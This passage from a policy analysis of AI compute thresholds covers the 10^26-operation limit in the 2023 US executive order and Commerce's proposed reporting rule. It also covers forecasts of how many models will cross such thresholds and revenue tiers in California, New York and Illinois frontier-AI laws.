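Scharre's rate gives the right month for Grok-3's release, while the rates that better describe the long-run trend give dates nine to eleven months too early. The match is probably luck. The starting point was also uncertain, because the estimate for GPT-4 relied on leaked information. If the true figure had been half the estimate, the expected crossing would have come six months later at fourfold annual growth and ten months later at Scharre's rate.

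The choice of number mattered about as much as the growth rate. Some proposals at the time would have started at 10^27, ten times the order's limit. With four- to fivefold annual growth, the first model would have crossed that higher limit 17 to 20 months after one crossed the order's, between August 2025 and January 2026. But the largest run in Epoch AI's summary was still about 5 × 10^26 in the summer of 2026, so a limit of 10^27 might not have covered any publicly known model for nearly three years.

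### Commerce's proposed rule

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, proposed a permanent reporting system in the Federal Register (2024). Each quarter, a company would notify the bureau if it had carried out a training run above 10^26 operations, acquired a cluster above the limit, or planned to do either within six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company that stopped such work would have to confirm this for seven more quarters.

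Because of the six-month horizon, the rule could apply to developers that had not yet trained a model above the threshold. At fivefold growth a year, the largest run grows about 2.2-fold in six months, so a developer keeping pace with the trend would have to start notifying the bureau when its largest completed run was still under half the threshold. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) mentions a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The fine is small beside the roughly $70 million that Heim and Koessler estimated for 10^26 operations, though the prospect of prison might have encouraged compliance.

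Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, all of them well-resourced technology firms. The range was wide even though the bureau had already sent a mandatory survey, on January 26, 2024, to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, such models. The bureau presumably knew more than it published, since the law treats the answers as confidential. It expected the new reports to take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours per company if there were 15.

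The estimate had a legal function that involved another embedded forecast. US agencies must analyze how a rule affects small organizations unless they certify that the effect won't be significant. Commerce made that certification on the ground that small firms couldn't reach the thresholds. It acknowledged that more companies would cross them over the next few years, but thought that its updates to the thresholds might limit the increase. The reasoning was sound for 2024, but it would hold in later years only if the Secretary raised the thresholds or computing stayed too expensive for small firms.

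Commerce kept 10^26 and asked the public to comment on it. It changed or clarified several details around the number:

- A multiplication followed by an addition, the basic step in training, counts as two operations. Otherwise a company could have halved its total by counting each pair as one.
- "Training" includes later stages such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. However, the limit applied to a "training run", whereas the order had referred to all the computing power used to train a model. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The model is over the order's limit, but under the proposal the answer would depend on whether the two stages made up one run.
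- A cluster no longer had to be in a single data center, which removed an assumption about how companies would build them. Its connections had to be faster than 300 gigabits per second, up from 100, so clusters with slower networks dropped out.

### The first crossing and the end of the order

The rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. Executive Order 14179 then required agencies to review what they had done under the 2023 order and suspend, revise or rescind anything inconsistent with the new policy. In the fifteen months the 2023 order was in force, no developer released a model above 10^26 operations, as far as Epoch AI's data show.

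The duty to report applied to planned and ongoing training, so the order could cover models released after it was revoked. Grok-3 came out less than six weeks after the revocation. A run of just over 10^26 operations takes about four weeks on a cluster at the order's limit, and developers usually need more time for later training and testing. So xAI had very probably started the main run while the order was in force, and may well have finished it. The same reasoning applies to any other company that was training or planning a model of that size in 2024. Whether xAI reported Grok-3 isn't public.

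The January 2024 survey is the only round of reporting that Commerce described in its proposal. That month, the White House announced that Commerce had begun requiring companies to report on their most powerful models, including safety test results, and Mayer Brown concluded that the announcement referred to this survey. The government therefore got some information months before any model could have crossed the threshold, assuming the faster growth rates. Commerce selected the survey's recipients by name, which is feasible when there are at most a handful of companies and makes a precise threshold less important.

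The officials' forecast was only partly right. A company did soon train a model with more than 10^26 operations, as they expected. But for nearly two years after GPT-4, developers built better models without using five times its compute, and most of the "next generation" that officials had in mind was below the limit. Scientific American's version of the forecast also did not come true while the order was in force, because OpenAI released GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 only in 2025, after the order was revoked.

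### The biological limit

The limit for biological models was a thousand times lower and became outdated sooner. Fist thought a separate limit made a lot of sense because a narrow biological model was a clear way for someone to do great harm in the near term. As an example, Fist cited a study in which researchers ran an AI drug-discovery system in reverse. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the system, MegaSyn, proposed tens of thousands of toxic molecules in under six hours, including known chemical agents and new compounds that it predicted would be at least as deadly.

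But MegaSyn designs drug molecules, and the order's limit covered models trained primarily on biological sequences, such as DNA or protein sequences. The limit probably would not have applied to a model like MegaSyn, however much compute it used. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* also notes that DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took very little compute compared with frontier language models, and suggests that in some fields the compute needed may be too low for a threshold to be practical.

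The limit also covered models that seemed harmless, such as xTrimoPGLM, the protein model in Hooker's critique. Commerce left biological models out of the September 2024 proposal and planned to cover them in a separate survey. Setting a limit just above existing models works best when most models in a field improve with size in roughly the same way. That was broadly true of language models in 2023, but biological models differ much more in what they do and how much compute they need.

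### How 10^26 spread

Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024, less than four months after the order, with the same compute threshold. To be covered, a model also had to cost at least $100 million to train, and KSL reported that no publicly available model met both conditions. Fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a new covered model. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz objected to the threshold itself, asking what would happen if a cure for cancer needed a model of that size. This objection is much weaker against a duty to test or report than against a ban, because such a duty wouldn't stop anyone from training the model.

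The federal AI Diffusion rule of January 2025 applied the 10^26 threshold to exports of model weights, the trained parameters of a model. Grok-3 came out a month later. Until then, everyone who adopted the threshold had set it above the models they knew about.

By the time California adopted the 10^26 limit in SB 53 in September 2025, Grok 3 had already passed it and Grok 4 had reached roughly 5 × 10^26 operations. The limit had been five times the largest known training run in 2023, but it was now about a fifth of the largest. To restore the original margin, California would have needed a limit of about 2.5 × 10^27. New York and Illinois later adopted 10^26 as well.

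Setting a limit below the largest models can be a deliberate choice, as it was in the EU, but it is a different policy from the 2023 order's and depends on a different forecast. The order depended on someone crossing its limit soon. The state laws apply to existing models from the start, but they depend on the models above the limit remaining the most important ones. That was already doubtful by September 2025, because most of the best models were still below it.

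Legislators probably kept the number because they could defend a figure that the federal government had already used, and because a company selling in several states would need to do the calculation only once. These reasons are sensible, but they are unrelated to what a model at 10^26 can do. Hooker's complaint that nobody had justified this number over a higher or lower one therefore applies more strongly to the legislation that copied the number than to the original order, which at least set it just above every known model.

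The federal government has since moved away from a public number. President Trump's order of June 2026 bases its threshold on the classified cyber tests, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. The government therefore doesn't have to predict how compute will grow or how well it will track capability. But outside developers can't work out in advance whether a planned model will be covered, as they could with 10^26. That matters less than it would under the 2023 order because, as Axios reported, the new order doesn't compel companies to share information about their latest models.

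## Estimating how many models and developers a threshold will capture

Anyone who writes a compute threshold into law needs some idea of how many models will cross it and how soon, because a regulator can read every safety report closely if there are ten models but has to sample if there are several hundred. The Commerce Department's estimate of zero to 15 companies covered only 2024.

In December 2023, as EU negotiators neared their final talks on the AI Act, the nonprofit The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* counted two models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, one from OpenAI and one, still to be confirmed, from the startup Inflection. It found none above 10^26 and eight, from six companies, between 10^24 and 10^25. It estimated the total investment in a model, including chips, at about €61 million for 10^24 FLOP, €234 million for 10^25 and €2 billion for 10^26, which it considered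 consistent with the small number of companies that had built such models. It found that even the strictest version of the EU rules then under discussion would add only 0.07% to 1.34% to that investment, and so recommended binding requirements from 10^24 upward.

High costs didn't keep the field small for long. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, from 12 developers. A lower threshold had filled up more slowly. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) reports two models above 10^23 FLOP in 2017, five by 2020, 32 by 2022 and 127 by October 2024, with 94 more that probably exceeded it. Going from two models to about 30 took five years at 10^23 and about 18 months at 10^25. (Hindsight explains some of the difference. Epoch's list includes GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023 and The Future Society didn't count separately.)

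### From a compute budget to a number of models

A forecaster can turn trends in compute into a count of models in six steps:

1. Project the total compute that all developers will spend on training in each future year.
2. Project the share that the largest run will take.
3. Assume how developers will spread the rest over smaller runs, usually from the pattern of past years.
4. Draw individual models from that distribution.
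5. Count the models above the threshold, and add them to those from earlier years.
6. Repeat the exercise many times with different values for the uncertain inputs, which gives a range.

Suppose, with invented figures, that developers use 2 × 10^27 operations for training in one year and that the largest run uses a fifth of this, or 4 × 10^26. Half of the remainder goes to four runs of 2 × 10^26 each, 30% of it goes to 16 runs of 3 × 10^25 each, and the rest goes to runs below 10^25. If each run produces one model, a fixed threshold of 10^26 covers five models. If every run is five times larger the next year, the 16 mid-sized runs use 1.5 × 10^26 operations each, and the fixed threshold covers 21 new models. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run covers five models in both years, because it also rises fivefold.

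Let N(x) be the number of models released in a year that use at least a fraction x of the largest run's compute. If the largest run takes L operations, a fixed threshold of T operations catches N(T/L) new models that year. As L grows, T/L shrinks, so the threshold catches runs that are smaller relative to the largest one, and these are far more numerous. With a relative threshold of one tenth of the largest run's compute, x stays at one tenth, so the yearly count changes only if developers release more models overall or train them with amounts of compute closer to the largest run's.

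The yearly count of models above a fixed threshold can't accelerate forever, because it can't exceed the total number of models that developers release. In Epoch AI's projections, the number of models above 10^26 accelerates but grows more slowly than an exponential.

### Kumar and Manning's forecast

Kumar and Manning used this procedure in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published in April 2025. They cite estimates that about 30 publicly available models were above 10^25 FLOP at the time and two were above 10^26.

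| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

By contrast, they expect only 14 to 16 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run.

The forecast implies that the European and American thresholds will increasingly cover the same models. In April 2025, about 30 models were above the EU's limit, and two of them were also above the American one, which is ten times higher. At the median forecasts for 2028, about half of the models above the EU's limit would also be above the American one.

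The estimate of 14 to 16 models covers only new models each year, so a regulator's workload would stay steady only if older models stopped being covered as the frontier advanced. If every model stayed covered, the regulator would be supervising about 60 after four years, slightly fewer than Kumar and Manning's median for 10^26.

### Epoch AI's projection

A month later, Epoch AI published a projection that starts from the largest training run and uses the total budget only as a check at the end. It calculates the size of the largest run from what the developer spends on the computing cluster, how much computation a dollar buys, and how long training lasts. It initially assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip costs $24,000 to $48,000, including its share of servers and networking, and runs at 20% to 60% of its theoretical speed for about 100 days. In the median scenario, spending grows about threefold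 a year, computation per dollar about 1.3-fold, and duration about 13% at first. Training compute therefore keeps growing at roughly its historical rate, which Epoch put at 4.6-fold a year.

The next step is to estimate how compute is distributed among smaller runs. Epoch expressed the compute of each notable model from 2010 to 2024 as a fraction of the largest run's compute at the time. A model is notable if, for example, it set a new state of the art, was highly cited or had many users. Epoch then extrapolated the number of notable models per year, which had grown 18% annually, and the number using more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, which had grown 11% annually. To estimate how many models will exceed a threshold, it drew the projected numbers of models from the historical distribution of compute fractions.

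For the inputs that mattered most and were easiest to interpret, Epoch set out three scenarios:

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of these, above a tenth of the largest run | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
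| Models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

A higher threshold delays the growth in the number of models captured but does not prevent it. In the median scenario, models above 10^27 FLOP appear about a year after those above 10^26, and there are more than 100 of them by 2030.

The most important assumption depends on how far ahead one looks. In the first years, the number of models above 10^26 is very sensitive to how many developers follow closely behind the leader. By 2030, this hardly matters because 10^26 is then an average amount of compute for a notable model. The total number of models and the spread of compute among them matter more. Epoch found that using the spread from an unusual year could change the count by up to a factor of two. Chip speed and training length made little difference throughout the forecast.

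Epoch also tested a simplified version of the method on past data by predicting how many new models would exceed each of four high thresholds in 2024. The predictions were off by an average of five models per threshold with data only up to 2022, and by 8.5 with data only up to 2019. An error of five is small when 80 models exceed a threshold, but it can be larger than the total count for a new threshold that only a handful of models have crossed.

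The projections for 2030 probably also undercount the models a law would cover. They include only notable models with a compute estimate, and models far behind the frontier seldom qualify. In May 2025, at least 324 models were probably above 10^23 FLOP, but only 84 of them were notable and had a specific estimate. In the median scenario, the largest training run of 2030 uses more than a thousand times the American threshold of 10^26 operations, so a model just above that threshold would be about as obscure then as one just above 10^23 was in 2025. If the same ratio held, the 235 projected models would imply a total of roughly 900.

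### Why the two forecasts differ

Epoch's median rises from about 80 models above 10^26 at the start of 2028 to 235 two years later. This implies roughly 150 at the end of 2028, nearly twice Kumar and Manning's median and about at the top of their range. Epoch counts only notable models, which should make its figure lower than theirs.

The two forecasts probably differ mainly because they treat the compute budget differently. In Kumar and Manning's procedure, total compute limits the number of large models, since compute used for one large run isn't available for another. Epoch AI extrapolates the largest run and the number of models separately, then adds up the resources they would need. At first, its median scenario needed an unreasonable amount of electricity in 2030, so Epoch lowered its assumed spending on the largest cluster from about $300 billion to $200 billion. Even then, training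 would need around 50 gigawatts, half of what Epoch expected all AI data centers in the world to use.

More recent data suggest that the budget will matter. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If total training compute also grows 2.5-fold a year while the largest run grows fivefold, the largest run's share of the total doubles annually. That can't go on for long, and while it does, a smaller share is left for other developers. Either the largest runs will grow more slowly or fewer developers will keep up with them, and either change would bring the count closer to Kumar and Manning's.

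The shortage would have to become severe, though, to keep models below 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to 1.7 million H100 chips in 2025, about 17 times as much as in 2023. At 40% of theoretical speed, all of that capacity could perform 10^26 operations in under two days. OpenAI needs most of it to serve users and run experiments, but whether a large developer chooses to stay under the threshold now depends mainly on what kind of model it wants to build.

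### Estimating compute that developers don't disclose

Checking these forecasts requires knowing how much compute was used to train existing models, which most leading developers no longer publish. The best estimates start from a model's size and training data, or from the chips used to train it and how long they ran. Of the estimates for the 33 models on the mid-2025 list, Epoch AI labels only nine as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. Eight of the speculative entries have no number. Epoch included OpenAI's video generator Sora, for instance, because its output was better than that of a Meta system trained with slightly less than 10^25 FLOP, and because OpenAI had plenty of computing power.

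For language models without published details, Epoch estimates training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute is known. It then finds the compute at which the curve matches the undisclosed model's score, and takes the median across benchmarks. Newer models score higher with the same compute, so Epoch fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. To measure the error, it left out each known model in turn and estimated its compute from the others. On average the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.

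Errors of that size can put a model on the wrong side of a legal limit. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B was trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU's threshold of 10^25, but the method's estimate is 1.5 × 10^25. Of the 25 models on the list that have a numerical estimate, 12 are at 2.2 × 10^25 or less. Epoch also named 22 models that it believes are below 10^25 but can't confidently rule out, so the true number above the threshold in mid-2025 could in principle have been as high as 55.

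Some of Epoch's entries depend on judgment. Inflection reported that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch listed it at 10^25 FLOP because it outperformed Inflection-2, which was trained with that much compute. This inference is weak, because developers regularly get better results from less compute, but it would determine whether a law with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP covered the model.

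The method is least useful for the newest models. Reasoning models owe part of their scores to computation done while answering, so Epoch doesn't apply it to them. Epoch also avoided it for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, a later release whose better algorithms would have made its training run look larger than it was. Epoch AI's *AI Models*, the page for its full database, gives margins of a factor of 3 in either direction for "confident" figures, 10 for "likely" ones and 30 for "speculative" ones. Taken at face value, the margin on the speculative figure of 1.5 × 10^26 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 puts the true value anywhere from 5 × 10^24 to 4.5 × 10^27. Epoch's reasoning about Opus 4 supports a much narrower range, from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, but the American limit is in the middle of it.

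### How the projections have held up

Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 includes two models above 10^26 FLOP, Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Claude Opus 4. Its figure for GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10^25, is almost certainly too low. In September 2025, Epoch AI wrote that training GPT-4.5 probably cost slightly less than the roughly $500 million xAI spent on Grok 4. Since Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations, a similar budget would put GPT-4.5 well above the American limit. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) cites an Epoch estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5, which is higher than the old figure for GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 very likely took less compute than GPT-4.5.

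Four identifiable models, counting Grok 4 and GPT-4.5, had passed 10^26 by the end of 2025, compared with Epoch AI's median projection of ten. The gap could be smaller, because some models without a numerical estimate, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, may also have passed 10^26. If the gap is real, it is about the size of the error in the back-test, although the back-test had a horizon of two years and this projection only seven months. Epoch's staff had been further off in July 2024, when they gave, on average, a one in ten chance of more than 25 such models by 2026.

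The most likely cause is the shift toward reinforcement learning on smaller models. Epoch's projection assumed that developers would keep using compute as they had before, which Epoch acknowledged was an open question.

Epoch AI's median estimate for the start of 2027 is about 30 models, and public data aren't enough to tell whether developers will have reached it. Outsiders guess that newer models used much more compute than Grok 4, the largest training run known to Epoch. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for a model that is "probably" Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. That would be more than twice Grok 4's compute, but about half of what a year of fivefold growth would have produced. If several leading developers have each trained a few models at that scale, the true count is probably between Epoch's conservative figure of ten and its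 median of 30.

The forecast for 10^25 is harder to fault so far. To get from about 30 models to Kumar and Manning's median of 165 by the end of 2028, developers would have to release an average of about 37 a year. They added about 21 a year between The Future Society's count and Epoch's list, so the rate would have to rise, as expected under a fixed threshold. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the limit in the coming months, while the European Commission had not committed to changing it.

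All these counts leave out unannounced models. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* estimates that a developer could reach 10^25 FLOP with about $31 million of hardware, split into clusters too small to fall under any proposed registration requirement. Reaching 10^26 that way would cost about $3.8 billion. A few hidden models above the EU's limit are therefore conceivable, but ones above the American limit are much less likely.

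### Models, families and developers

How many models a company has depends on when a new version counts as a new model. Epoch AI's projection counts separate large training runs, so it treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model, because DeepSeek produced R1 by training V3 further. Epoch cites guidelines for the EU AI Act that treat a modified model as distinct if the modification took more than a third of the original training compute. V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so a modification would need more than 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Almost no variant could have met this test when later training took about 1% as much compute as pre-training. More variants will meet it as developers use more compute for reinforcement learning, and the number of legally distinct models could jump even if developers train no new base models.

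OpenAI is an example of how far the counts can diverge. It has eight entries on the mid-2025 list: GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5, o1, o3 and Sora. Epoch thinks that OpenAI probably built the reasoning models o1 and o3 on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If that model was GPT-4o itself, counting only separate large training runs gives six instead of eight. Counting product families (GPT, the o-series and Sora) gives three. OpenAI could have to file eight reports under a law that requires one for each model, but it would have to publish only one safety framework under a law that requires one from each developer.

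Most of the models come from a few developers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 19 of the 33 entries on Epoch AI's list, and the other nine developers have one or two each. Both forecasts are of the number of models, and Epoch lists forecasting the number of developers as future work. The number of developers can't simply be derived from the number of models, because the models can multiply without any new developers. If the existing 12 developers each released three new models above 10^25 every year, slightly fewer than OpenAI has managed, the total would reach about 160 by the end of 2028, almost exactly Kumar and Manning's median.

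Some of the 12 developers will stop training large models, and others outside the group will start. Trends in compute are little help in predicting who the new developers will be. One of the 12 is the Saudi oil company Aramco, whose Metabrain model took an estimated 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, just enough to cross the EU's threshold.

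## Adding a revenue threshold as a hedge

A drafter who can't predict which developers will cross a compute threshold can add a second test based on revenue. The main reason to do so is that compute is getting cheaper. Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in 2024. If a dollar keeps buying 49% more compute each year, the same run will cost about $21 million in 2027 and $6.4 million in 2030, which many startups and a few university laboratories could afford. Under a compute threshold alone, they would owe the same duties as Google. Adding a revenue threshold limits the heaviest duties to developers that exceed both thresholds.

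| | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue below $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| **Model above 10^26 operations** | Full duties, as intended | Light duties. This spares a startup that crosses the line because compute got cheap, but also a rich laboratory with nothing to sell. |
| **Model below 10^26 operations** | No duties. This spares banks and retailers that a revenue test alone would cover, but misses a dangerous model that a large company trained efficiently. | No duties. This spares ordinary small developers, but misses a dangerous small model. |

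Requiring developers to meet both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold can only shrink the group that the compute threshold would cover alone. This hedges against covering too many developers, but not against missing models that better algorithms make dangerous below 10^26 operations. A drafter worried about missing those models would join the tests with "or". One bill in the Illinois General Assembly did this by defining a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations or more than $100 million of compute. But if 10^26 operations cost only $70 million, any model above the dollar limit is already above the compute limit, so the dollar test added almost nothing.

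### From training cost to revenue

California's SB 1047 of 2024 added a second test, a training cost of $100 million, to its threshold of 10^26 operations. Developers had to reasonably estimate the cost from average cloud prices at the start of training, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech. A company that owned its chips would therefore arrive at the same figure as one that rented them, which answers one of the usual objections to cost limits. The dollar amounts were also easy to explain. Zvi's *Guide to SB 1047* mentioned only dollars in its short answer to whether developers needed to worry about the bill.

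At Heim and Koessler's price, $100 million bought 1.4 × 10^26 operations in 2024, so the cost test was stricter from the start. By 2030, the same sum would buy about 1.6 × 10^27. SB 1047's compute threshold would in effect have risen by 49% a year without anyone updating it. A clause preserved in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* adjusted the dollar amounts for inflation from 2026, which would have made the threshold rise slightly faster. The largest training runs were growing about fivefold a year, so the bill would still have covered more models over time, but fewer than a fixed compute limit would have.

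A state agency could have changed the compute thresholds from 2027, but not the dollar amounts, according to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*. The agency could have raised the compute threshold to cover fewer models, but lowering it would have had almost no effect, because a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations wouldn't have cost $100 million. The test for fine-tuning required 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million. That much compute cost about $21 million in 2024, so the dollar amount wouldn't have exempted anyone until about two years later.

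New York's legislature used the same two numbers in the RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025). It also counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million. The act's duties applied only to a "large developer", meaning one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on training such models. The spending total mattered for distillation, since any other frontier model already cost more than $100 million to train. A company that spent $6 million distilling someone else's model would have trained a frontier model without becoming a large developer.

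In SB 53, California moved from a cost threshold to a revenue threshold, which an earlier version of the bill set at $100 million a year. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the increase to $500 million was one of several changes that addressed opponents' concerns. The same amendments created two tiers, with lighter duties for every developer above 10^26 operations and heavier duties for those with more resources. The committee also acknowledged that the compute needed for a catastrophically harmful model might fall as training became more efficient, which a revenue test can't correct for.

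New York then adopted California's version. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) reported that Governor Kathy Hochul and legislative leaders had agreed to replace the act's cost thresholds before she signed it in December 2025. The new revenue test is identical to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois used the same pair of tests in SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

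A uniform definition is convenient for companies, but New York gave up two useful provisions to get it, the distillation clause and the link to AI spending. The distillation clause was the only provision in these laws aimed at a known weakness of compute thresholds. Because of the link to spending, the act as first passed would have made a laboratory with no customers a large developer once it had spent $100 million on training frontier models, whereas under the amended act it could spend $10 billion and stay in the lower tier.

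The switch to revenue also has an odd effect on universities. Few could spend $100 million on a training run, but many have revenue far above $500 million, and Stanford's is in the billions. The amended New York law, as introduced in the New York State Senate (2026), exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities and the Empire AI research consortium. The California and Illinois texts have no such exemption. A rich private university that trained a model above 10^26 operations would therefore apparently count as a large frontier developer, while a startup below the revenue threshold with an identical model would not.

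### What each tier has to do

Under the three state laws, a frontier developer is anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

| Duty | Who owes it | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its intended uses | Every frontier developer | All three states |
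| Report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone | Every frontier developer | Within 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois |
| Avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Every frontier developer | All three states |
| Refrain from retaliating against safety staff who report serious dangers | Every frontier developer | California and Illinois |
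| Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk | Large frontier developers | All three states |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments with each new model | Large frontier developers | All three states |
| Send the state summaries of risks from using models internally | Large frontier developers | All three states |
| Register with the state and help pay for the regulator | Large frontier developers | New York and Illinois |
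| Hire an independent auditor every year | Large frontier developers | Illinois |

The framework and audit duties in Illinois's law start in 2028, a year after its other provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The revenue threshold largely determines whether a state's attorney general can fine a developer for breaking the law, because the main civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. This makes the gap between the tiers wider than the table shows. The fines go up to $1 million per violation in California, and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois. A smaller frontier developer that conceals a critical incident breaks the law but doesn't face these fines, although a California employee who suffers retaliation can still sue.

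The laws are less clear about a large company that fine-tunes someone else's model. This could matter to many firms, since about 9,100 US companies had sales above $500 million in 2024, according to *More on SB 53*, a critical commentary on the bill. *More on SB 53* concludes that a bank or retailer can avoid the upper tier by licensing a model and customizing it. A reader replied that the compute count includes both the original training and later fine-tuning, so the bank might inherit the original developer's total. California's definition of a frontier developer refers to computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", which supports the commentary's interpretation, and New York copied that wording. Illinois omits those words, so the question is more open there.

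### Applying both tests to real developers

Any list of covered companies is partly guesswork. New York and Illinois will each publish the names of large frontier developers that register. Until then, the estimates from earlier sections and what people know about the companies' finances give a rough picture:

| Developer | Largest training run with a public estimate | 2025 revenue, including affiliates | Likely status in California in 2026 |
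|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5, probably well above 10^26 | Far above $500 million | Large frontier developer |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, possibly above 10^26 | Far above $500 million | Probably a large frontier developer |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4, about 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative) | Far above $500 million | Probably a large frontier developer |
| xAI | Grok 4, about 5 × 10^26 | Above $500 million | Large frontier developer |
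| Safe Superintelligence | None | Probably close to zero | Frontier developer at most |
| DeepSeek | V3, 3.3 × 10^24 | Unclear | Not covered, unless a later model crossed 10^26 |
| Aramco | Metabrain, 1.1 × 10^25 | Far above $500 million | Not covered |

The compute test is meant to exclude companies like Aramco, which has enormous revenue from oil but a fairly small model.

Safe Superintelligence is the clearest example of a developer with a lot of money and little revenue. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded it in 2024. It raised $1 billion within months and about $2 billion more the next year, with no product on sale. At the price Heim and Koessler give, $3 billion would pay for more than 40 training runs of 10^26 operations. It isn't publicly known whether the company has done one. If it has, California requires a short report when the company releases the model,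 but not a safety framework.

xAI shows why the laws count affiliates. When it released Grok-3 in February 2025, it had only recently started selling AI services, and its own revenue for 2024 was almost certainly below $500 million. On its own figures, it would therefore have been in the lower tier. But the laws add up the revenue of all companies under common control. Elon Musk also controlled the social network X, which merged with xAI the following month and had revenue in the billions. xAI does publish a safety framework under California's law, although Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls it "barebones".

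The affiliate rule depends on control, so it doesn't count minority investors' revenue. Amazon and Google have put billions of dollars into Anthropic, and Microsoft has done the same with OpenAI, but their revenue wouldn't count toward either developer's total unless they controlled that developer. A technology giant could therefore pay for most of a young laboratory's computing without moving the laboratory into the upper tier. The rule could also be hard to apply to DeepSeek, whose founder controls a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer. The fund's revenue would count, but an American state attorney general might have trouble finding out how much it is.

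### The forecast behind $500 million

A revenue threshold also relies on a forecast that developers able to build the most dangerous models will already be earning a lot of money. Recent history suggests that the money often comes later. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its 2022 revenue was a small fraction of $500 million. Even with a compute threshold low enough to include GPT-4, the joint test would have put OpenAI in the lower tier at release.

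Anthropic's growth shows how much the choice of year can matter. According to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, its annualized revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12) was about $100 million at the start of 2024 and $1 billion a year later. If growth was steady, annualized revenue passed $500 million around September 2024, but revenue for the full calendar year would have been only about $390 million because most of the growth came late. Had SB 53 been in force in 2025, Anthropic would have been in the lower tier when it released Claude Opus 4 that May. It would have moved up only in January 2026, more than 15 months after its annualized revenue passed $500 million. At fivefold growth a year, the largest training runs grow about eightfold in that time.

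California's concession of raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million only briefly delays coverage for a successful developer. A company growing tenfold a year would cross from one to the other in a little over eight months. On the revenue figures above, with calendar-year accounting, Anthropic would have reached the upper tier one year later than under the lower threshold. The change makes a lasting difference to companies that grow slowly or never find many customers.

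Critics also warn that companies may keep their revenue just below the threshold. *More on SB 53* cites French firms that avoid hiring a fiftieth employee because new obligations start at that size. This seems a minor concern at $500 million. A company would have to turn away sales to avoid publishing documents that most of its larger competitors already publish, and the maximum fine for a first violation is only 0.2% of that $500 million. Illinois also gives a developer 90 days after it first qualifies before the audit requirement starts.

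SB 1047 would have adjusted its dollar amounts for inflation, but none of the three state laws adjusts its $500 million threshold. With 3% inflation, the threshold would be worth about $372 million in today's money after ten years. That decline is slow for an industry where revenue can grow tenfold in one year. The lack of adjustment would matter mainly if the laws went unamended for decades, which is unlikely because much else in them would be out of date by then. California's yearly review of its definitions also covers the revenue test.

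### Regulating companies instead of models

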